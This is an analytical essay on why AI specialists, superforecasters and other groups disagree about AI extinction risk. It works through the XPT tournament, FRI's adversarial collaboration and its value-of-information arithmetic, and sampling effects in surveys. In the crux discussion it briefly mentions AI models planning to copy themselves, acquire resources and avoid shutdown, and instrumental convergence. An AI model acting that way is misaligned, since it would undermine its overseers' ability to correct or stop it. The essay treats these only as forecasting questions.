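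Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%. Karger concludes, correctly, that experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. But anyone can calculate a rate from the long record of asteroid impacts. The agreement shows that both groups can use such a record when one exists, and none exists for advanced AI.

### Why the debate changed few minds

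FRI paid participants for persuading others, but found that few changed their minds, even among the most active. It couldn't measure convergence on the shorter-term questions because too few people had answered them early in the tournament.

Participants have said that the debate was often limited. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions were far too many and would have preferred to argue about a few central ones. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had about a dozen teammates, most of whom he knew only by anonymous usernames. A third doubted that such complicated subjects could be debated well in comment threads. Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to drop out (51% compared with 19%), so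 the remaining superforecasters had fewer experts to argue with.

But a better debate might not have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up. Karger says its participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the topic and hardly converged either.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considered other explanations on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One was that the incentives were bad, since nobody can enjoy having been right about extinction. He found this unconvincing because most of the rewards were for other things, such as guessing other people's forecasts. He also pointed out that surviving until 2100 would hardly show which group had been right. Suppose a reader considers the forecasts of 3% and 0.38% equally credible. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, her confidence in the lower one should rise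 only to

0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

Alexander also doubted that the forecasters were incompetent, because both groups gave sensible answers wherever there was past data, such as on global warming. He took more seriously the possibility that they knew too little about the subject. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

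The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. Between summer 2022 and Alexander's post a year later, Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. If the XPT superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, they would have reached about 5%, still less than half of the AI specialists' 12%. When FRI asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, most kept their old estimates. Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real. He lowered his own estimate of extinction from AI, but only from 33% to 20–25%, far above both groups' estimates.

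### Timelines explain only part of the gap

The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the AI specialists did, in 2060 rather than 2046, which might explain why they worried less. We can check this because FRI, in a survey after the tournament, asked participants to suppose that certain things had happened by 2070. The table shows their median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100.

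| Assumption | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| AGI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| World output has grown by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |

The first row differs from the tournament's 3% and 0.38% because it includes only people who also answered the later survey. The 1% and the 0.38%, which some accounts compare, therefore come from different sets of people.

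Assuming AGI lowers the ratio only from 8.9 to 6, and the gap in percentage points grows from 1.8 to 5. The ratio would fall close to 1 if different dates for AGI caused the whole disagreement, so most of the disagreement concerns what happens after AGI arrives. Assuming very fast economic growth lowers the ratio more, to 3. Only 21 to 23 AI specialists answered these questions, so a few different answers could have changed the ratios noticeably.

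The superforecasters' numbers are also hard to reconcile. Their median date of 2060 for advanced AI implies at least a 50% chance of it by 2070. They put the risk of extinction at 1% if AGI exists by then, so the overall risk should be at least 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% they gave. One reason may be that the definitions differed. The later survey described AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the economy just as deeply, while the tournament's date referred to a list of capabilities. Medians of different questions also need not match any one person's answers.

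The groups disagreed about the economy in the tournament as well. Karger reports that the AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2 to 3% chance. They were much closer on what AI would be able to do. For example, the specialists expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

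In a 2026 study of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, experts differed more over AI's economic effects than over its pace. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict those effects, and most economists know little about future AI systems. Forecasts of extinction raise the same difficulty. Alexander divides extinction into three steps: human-level AI arrives, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. AI researchers probably know most about the first two, but the third also depends on weapons, logistics and how governments respond.

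### Better guessers gave lower risks

FRI found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of AI specialists by this measure put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for specialists overall. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the lower numbers deserve more weight. FRI says there is some evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it holds for forecasts out to 2100.

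The superforecasters scored better than the experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting with each other, so they may have scored higher only because they know their colleagues.

The scoring could also favour people with low estimates. Suppose that the true group median is 1%, that everyone assumes others think as they do, and that errors count in percentage points. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess 0.1% and miss by 0.9 points, while someone who believes 10% will miss by 9 points. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but the more worried person gets a far worse score. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI did overestimate how worried others were about its long-range risks. FRI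 could test this explanation by scoring the guesses by ratio and checking whether the best guessers still gave lower risks.

### What the labels select for

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team recruited thousands of online volunteers, named the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters", and put them in teams the following year. The volunteers' average age was 40, and 83% were men. They forecast outcomes up to about two years away, such as elections abroad or the price of gold.

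This is good evidence of skill, but mostly on questions with mid-range probabilities. Karger notes that most forecasting research uses questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A person who is excellent at telling 40% from 60% may have no special ability to tell 0.4% from 3%.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, calls the stronger claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% a common misconception. The 30% figure comes from a comparison that used the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much better individual superforecasters were. The review found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's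 groups have been about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved so far.

Groups chosen for forecasting skill or interest also disagree with one another. In summer 2022, the Metaculus estimate for a global catastrophe was 30%, while the XPT superforecasters gave 9% and the experts 20%. The Metaculus estimate was further from the superforecasters' than the experts' was. Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks.

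The XPT recruited its experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. It then chose the most qualified from hundreds of applicants. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

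To see how much this could matter, suppose that people who had attended such a meetup put the risk of extinction from AI at 8% on average, and that everyone else put it at 1%, whatever their profession. The averages would be

experts: 0.42 × 8% + 0.58 × 1% = 3.9%

superforecasters: 0.09 × 8% + 0.91 × 1% = 1.6%

The experts would then look more than twice as worried even though expertise made no difference. These numbers are invented, but FRI could make the real comparison by analyzing attendees and non-attendees separately. If experts gave higher risk estimates in both groups, the meetups couldn't explain the whole gap. A smaller gap would still be hard to interpret, because some people may attend such meetups after studying AI and becoming worried.

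The XPT's other results also suggest that something besides specialist knowledge influenced the forecasts. Participants who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. An AI specialist has no special knowledge of pathogens, so the pattern looks more like a general opinion about how fragile the world is. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that personality also mattered, because only unusually open-minded experts would join a months-long tournament about the end of the world, whereas superforecasters enter such tournaments as a hobby. He proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. If they also gave high risks after months of forecasting, expertise would explain less of the experts' estimates than it seems to.

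### A comparison based on the wrong column

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 public predictions of when AI would arrive and mistakenly reported that those of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. The result was much quoted for several years before Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it came from a misread spreadsheet. Both researchers agreed.

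The dataset recorded how each prediction was reached, but not whether the person who made it was an expert. One of the options was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala counted the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts', so an AI researcher who gave an argument for his date counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

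Errors of this kind make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that experts expect AI in 20 years on average and laypeople in 50, and that 30% of the predictions in each group really belong in the other. The averages become

"experts": 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 years

"laypeople": 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 years

The gap shrinks from 30 years to 12, and it would disappear if half of each group were misclassified. The reliability of a "no difference" finding therefore depends on how accurately people were sorted into groups.

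Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups:

| Group | Share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now differ, but Armstrong warned that the data was extremely sparse. The futurists resemble the AGI researchers more than other AI researchers do, so the groups in the table don't divide neatly by knowledge of AI. An interest in AGI may matter as much as technical training.

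### Comparing the gap with the spread inside each group

In LEAP's Wave 8, the newest results, superforecasters gave an earlier date for AGI (2047) than experts did (2050). In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the AI specialists'. These results don't show that the two groups have switched order, because LEAP used a different definition and its experts also include economists and policy researchers.

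Before explaining a three-year gap, it is worth asking whether it is large compared with the differences inside each group. A common measure divides the gap by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

If both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, d also determines the chance that a random member of group A gives a higher answer than a random member of group B. For two groups of equal size, d determines the share of the total variance in answers that group membership accounts for.

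| d | Chance that the member of group A is higher | Share of variance due to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 6% |
| 1 | 76% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 50% |

The Forecasting Research Institute didn't report in its summary of Wave 8 how widely the experts' median dates varied. The range it gave, 2039 to 2065, covers the middle half of a typical expert's own forecast. If that forecast follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 19 years. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts has contributed about as much variance as the uncertainty within their individual forecasts. If that holds here, the experts' median dates also have a standard deviation of about 19 years, and d is 3 ÷ 19 = 0.16. A randomly chosen expert would then name a later year than a randomly chosen superforecaster 54% of the time, so you would learn almost nothing about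 a forecaster's date from knowing her group.

The difference between two groups can be statistically significant even when their answers overlap heavily. With 89 people in one group and 80 in the other, as in the XPT, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations is enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. Yet in 42% of random pairs with one person from each group, the person from the lower group would give the higher answer. For very small probabilities, such as the risk of extinction, this calculation works better on log odds, because otherwise a few people who answer 30% or 50% account for nearly all the spread.

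Group differences can also change with the subject. LEAP's Wave 8 asked what AI would do over the next 20 years in the United States:

| Answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

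Experts and superforecasters agree about problem-solving, while the public is more doubtful. On relationships, experts agree with the public and superforecasters differ from both. Knowledge of AI might explain the split on problem-solving, but it doesn't easily explain why experts side with the public on relationships. Values and personal experience may influence these answers as much as knowledge does.

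### Researchers at companies and universities

People labelled "experts" can differ as much from each other as from everyone else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

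Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to that automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The groups overlapped, though, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

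Company researchers may know more, partly because they can see unreleased systems. One former employee said that people inside the companies had repeatedly watched arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. The interviews also suggest other causes. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a gap even if nobody learned anything at the companies. They also said that managers encourage discussion of the subject, whereas an academic said that raising it at a university can make a person look like a crackpot. More sceptical participants noted that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate.

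The four former employees had seen the companies from inside but no longer worked there. Their opinions were mixed. That could mean that people become more sceptical after leaving or that sceptics are more likely to leave, but four people are too few to show which.

The sample was also too selective to measure how large the division is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to an interview. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts or earlier participants, whom they had asked to recommend people with different opinions. Asking for different opinions helps to collect a wide range of arguments, but it can exaggerate disagreement. They also used an AI system, Claude, to sort the transcripts by position, so the classification may contain errors.

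Surveying researchers before and after they choose between a company and a university would show how much of the gap between the two groups' views comes from sorting. If their views diverged only afterwards, showing some of the academics the companies' unreleased results would help separate the effect of seeing newer systems from the effect of hearing new colleagues' opinions.

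## Reading studies that recruit groups with opposite views

Some organisers form groups by opinion instead of by profession. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with scholars who talked past each other. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, jointly gather it and publish the result, whichever side it supports.

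In April and May 2023, FRI followed up the XPT with an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nobody could gather the evidence to settle that during the study, so participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecast on the main question. They concentrated on cruxes that resolve by 2030.

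### Who took part and what they did

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11 people. The "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

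An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves most people alive would not count.

The study lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each.

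Critics of the XPT had said that its participants didn't converge because their debate was shallow, and this design largely addresses that criticism. In a survey at the end, each group described the other side's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. But they never asked participants whether the other group had understood them, and some said unprompted that it hadn't.

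### Forecasts before and after

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who moved towards the other group | 5 | 6 |
| People who moved away from it | 4 | 0 |

(One more skeptic only corrected a typing error.)

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but debate explains little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, by 55 points in total. Three of them, who cited regulation or a more serious public response to AI risk, accounted for 38 of those points, including one who went from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react.

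Another participant's forecast fell from 65% to 55%, partly because of the discussions. This person had moved ten percentage points of probability to futures in which AI takes over without driving humanity extinct, which FRI's definition of catastrophe doesn't include. The forecast fell even though the person had not become much more hopeful.

One skeptic, whose initial forecast was far below one in a million, noticed an inconsistency. This person saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. A forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts a person might hold later, so this one was already too low. For example, if there is an even chance of a tenfold rise and otherwise no change, today's forecast should be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as high.

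### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change her forecast. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. FRI asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), the probability of a catastrophe if the crux comes true. The probability if it doesn't come true follows from these:

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

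One crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% overall and at 30.5% if METR reached that conclusion. The risk if it didn't is therefore (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) ÷ 0.685 = 19.4%.

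FRI measures the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, it is

KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

VOI is the average of this over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, Yael's result is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032. This number is hard to interpret alone, so FRI compares it with the maximum possible for her forecast, which is the VOI of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Yael's maximum is 0.234, so the METR crux provides about 1.4% of it. Someone who starts at 0.1% has a maximum of only 0.0034, because a crystal ball would almost certainly confirm what she already believes. Comparisons between skeptics and concerned participants should therefore use the percentages.

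A question has no value of information if neither answer would change the forecast. One example in the data files of the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* repository is a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but would stay at 3% whether or not that happened.

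Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person in both groups, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. A VOI of zero can mean that a topic people often treat as directly relevant to AI risk has little bearing on their forecasts, but it can also result from a badly chosen question. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being shut down, but the question about whether four peer-reviewed studies would demonstrate it scored zero. One concerned participant explained that such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult.

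### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. FRI defines the disagreement between forecasts a and b as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). VOD is the current disagreement minus the average disagreement after the question resolves. A negative VOD means the answer should increase their disagreement.

FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The METR crux had the highest median VOD, and the pair at that median was Yael and a skeptic with the alias Blake.

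| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average over the two outcomes, FRI needs a single probability for the crux. It takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

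0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

so the crux should close about 1 point, or 4.6% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2 points, or 5.35%. They calculate the percentage from the KL measure and then apply it to the gap in points. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes less worried.

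The result also depends on whose probability we use for the crux:

| Probability used | Expected gap after the crux resolves |
|---|---|
| Yael's, 31.5% | 22.7 points |
| Combined, 22.2% | 21.7 points |
| Blake's, 15% | 20.9 points |

On Yael's own probabilities, the crux should not narrow the gap, because Yael's forecast already equals the average of the two forecasts that might replace it. Blake expects Yael to come down because Blake thinks METR is less likely to find anything alarming. If both gave the crux the same probability, neither could expect the answer to bring them closer. A question can therefore have a positive VOD only if the two sides expect different things to happen by 2030, and it can have a low VOD even if they disagree hugely about what happens later.

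The pairs varied a lot around the median. The METR crux, in its long or short version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, but it would widen the disagreement in some pairs. A concerned participant with the alias Ume would go from 60% to 3% if METR found these abilities. Ume doubted that anyone would run such a dangerous test, and thought that a positive result would most likely come from a system that was already safe and was demonstrating its abilities.

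Five cruxes that would each close 5% of the gap would not necessarily close a quarter of it together. The same news could settle several questions at once, and FRI didn't ask for forecasts that assumed particular combinations of answers.

### The groups would learn from different evidence

The table gives the median VOI in each group as a percentage of the maximum, for five questions that resolve by 2030.

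| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named AI alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will METR or a similar body find the abilities described above? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median XPT superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
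| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. But we still don't know what evidence would persuade those people.

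The question about alignment researchers also had the most negative VOD. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate was close to zero, would not change it in either case and gave only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds. FRI's measure therefore predicts about 10% more disagreement between the two after the question resolves.

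Participants also disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their forecasts. FRI asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their forecast. Vincent and Stella are both in the concerned group. Vincent's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 30% to 60%, because such growth would require very powerful AI. Stella's would fall from 10% to 1%. The question counted only production by AI under human control, so Stella took a "yes" as proof that people had learned to control powerful systems. Participants could therefore agree on how likely explosive growth is and still disagree about how much danger it would signal.

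### How far to trust these answers

People may be poor at predicting how they will react to news. FRI asked twice about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these incidents would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

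Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but some lowered theirs substantially during the study when governments began to take notice.

These errors can make the best cruxes look better than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's most informative question and found that its median VOI was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. But the highest of up to 37 rough answers tends to be too high by chance. FRI checked its rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the original participants. A few questions stayed near the top for the concerned group, but much of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

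### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes and a longer period. The set included extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and median well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. (The median country scored 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
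|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, which are much closer together than 20% and 0.12%. The groups also agreed that AI will probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

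The two groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and obstacles to deployment. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

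Despite their similar totals, the groups still disagreed about the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% and 0.02%. Some of the agreement therefore comes from including milder disasters, and some from allowing more time. It may also reflect how little anyone knows about the year 3000, since people with no firm opinion can easily settle on 30% or 40%. Still, the survey shows that the skeptics didn't think AI was safe, and several said that even a 1% risk was worryingly high.

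### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the dispute rests partly on general views about the world. The skeptics assumed that change is usually slow and that complicated theories about the future tend to fail. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments and thought past trends were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. They pointed out that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction.

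Both groups argued that long chains of events are unlikely, but one applied this to extinction and the other to survival. Suppose that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same probabilities, the risk is about 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so to choose between the two descriptions, the groups would have to agree on what happens by default when AI becomes much more capable than people.

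It is plausible that the groups differ in general outlook, but FRI didn't measure participants' views on other subjects. It could test this explanation by asking them to judge theoretical arguments about, say, nuclear war or economics. If the people who distrust theoretical arguments about AI also distrusted these, that would support the explanation.

### What recruiting by opinion does to the results

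Because FRI chose people for their opinions, the distance between the groups doesn't show how divided the field is. In a field of 1,000 people, 978 might put the risk at 5%, 11 at 0.1% and 11 at 25%. A study that recruited only the two small groups would start with the same medians as FRI's, even though almost everyone in the field agrees.

Recruiting from the extremes also exaggerates disagreement when opinions have a more ordinary spread, such as a bell curve. The average person in the top tenth is then 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the average person in the bottom tenth is equally far below it, so the two groups are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Two people picked at random differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average (2 ÷ √π).

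This kind of recruitment can also make the groups' forecasts converge even if nobody is persuaded. Suppose the organisers use people's first answers both to select them and as the "before" forecast, and that the same person's answers at two different times correlate at 0.8. If the groups start 3.5 standard deviations apart, the expected gap when the organisers ask again is 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 standard deviations, a fall of one fifth due only to regression to the mean.

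FRI's gap also shrank by a fifth, but that match is probably a coincidence. FRI selected the skeptics by their 2022 answers and the concerned participants by reputation, then collected new forecasts at the start of the study. Most of the regression should have happened before those forecasts, and five of the 22 participants did begin outside the range FRI had recruited them for. Two skeptics gave 1.5% and 3%, and three concerned participants gave 4%, 9% and 10%. The broader definition of catastrophe may also have raised the skeptics' numbers.

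News is a bigger problem, because everyone could see the reaction to GPT-4. FRI could have separated the effect of news from that of debate by adding a comparison group, recruited in the same way and asked for forecasts on the same dates but kept out of the discussions. If the forecasts of that group's concerned members had fallen from 25% to 21%, debate would account for only one point of the five-point fall among the concerned members who did debate.

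*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), a later study of opposed groups, includes such a comparison. It recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judgments made after a debate between AI advisers with judgments made after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. Unlike forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, the claims already had accepted answers, so the researchers could check whether people became more accurate as well as whether they changed their minds.

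The choice of participants also limits what readers can conclude from the lack of persuasion. FRI wanted people who could explain their side clearly, and such people have probably heard the main objections before. Undecided researchers might have changed their views more. Since all the concerned participants were domain experts while most skeptics were superforecasters, readers also can't separate the effect of opinion from that of profession.

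Small changes of opinion are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars questioned described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned the conditions under which each side's theory holds, which can be valuable even if nobody switches sides. FRI's study was also useful in this way, because it produced reasons and conditional forecasts that a survey of 2,000 researchers would miss, and showed that the near-term questions people commonly argue about would do little to settle the disagreement.

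### Does lasting disagreement mean that someone is irrational?

Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out disagreements like this one. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational people with identical priors must have identical current probabilities if those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

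Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50%. Ann finds evidence that raises her odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Bob finds separate evidence that lowers his to 1 to 2, or 33%. When they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is without seeing it. Both multiply the odds, 4 × ½ = 2, and arrive at 67%.

This no longer works if their priors differ. Suppose Ann starts at 25% and Bob at 0.1%, and both agree that a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by ten. Ann goes to 77% and Bob to 1%. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 to 76 points. Rosenberg and colleagues think something similar happened in their study. Participants started with different priors and got little new evidence from discussion alone.

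Participants also lacked common knowledge. They could read each other's forecasts but didn't fully trust each other's reasoning. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said they wouldn't change their own forecasts at all if those researchers halved their estimates.

The theorem therefore gives no grounds for calling either group irrational, though either could be, since people can also disagree because of wishful thinking or loyalty to their friends. FRI did check whether each person's answers were consistent. For example, someone who gives a crux a 10% chance, and a catastrophe a 50% chance if the crux comes true, must put the overall risk at 5% or more. After FRI asked participants to correct such errors, only six of 647 sets of answers were still contradictory. That rules out some gross mistakes, but consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

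Aumann's result still matters somewhat for people who regard their opponents as equally careful and well informed, because they need a reason to trust their own starting point more than the other side's. During the study, one skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most other participants had given higher ones.

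## Telling a change of opinion from a change of participants

FRI's adversarial collaboration questioned the same 22 people at the start and the end, so its medians could move only if someone changed a forecast. Most reports that experts now expect AGI sooner are based on comparing two groups that overlap only partly or not at all, so the median can move without anyone changing their mind.

AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each survey, while LEAP questions the same people each time. Fresh samples reflect changes in who works in the field, so they are better for finding out what AI researchers believe now. A panel is better for finding out whether a year of news has changed anyone's mind.

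### How a median can move by itself

Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey, and 30 of them belong to a group that expects AGI early. A year later another 100 answer, and 50 of them belong to that group. Opinion within each group is the same both times.

| Date given for AGI | Share of early group | Share of the others | First survey (30 early, 70 others) | Second survey (50 early, 50 others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
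| 2035 | 60% | 0% | 18 people | 30 people |
| 2045 | 40% | 20% | 26 people | 30 people |
| 2050 | 0% | 40% | 28 people | 20 people |
| 2060 | 0% | 40% | 28 people | 20 people |

The median falls from 2050 in the first survey to 2045 in the second because the number of people who name 2045 or earlier rises from 44 to 60, even though neither group expects AGI any sooner than before.

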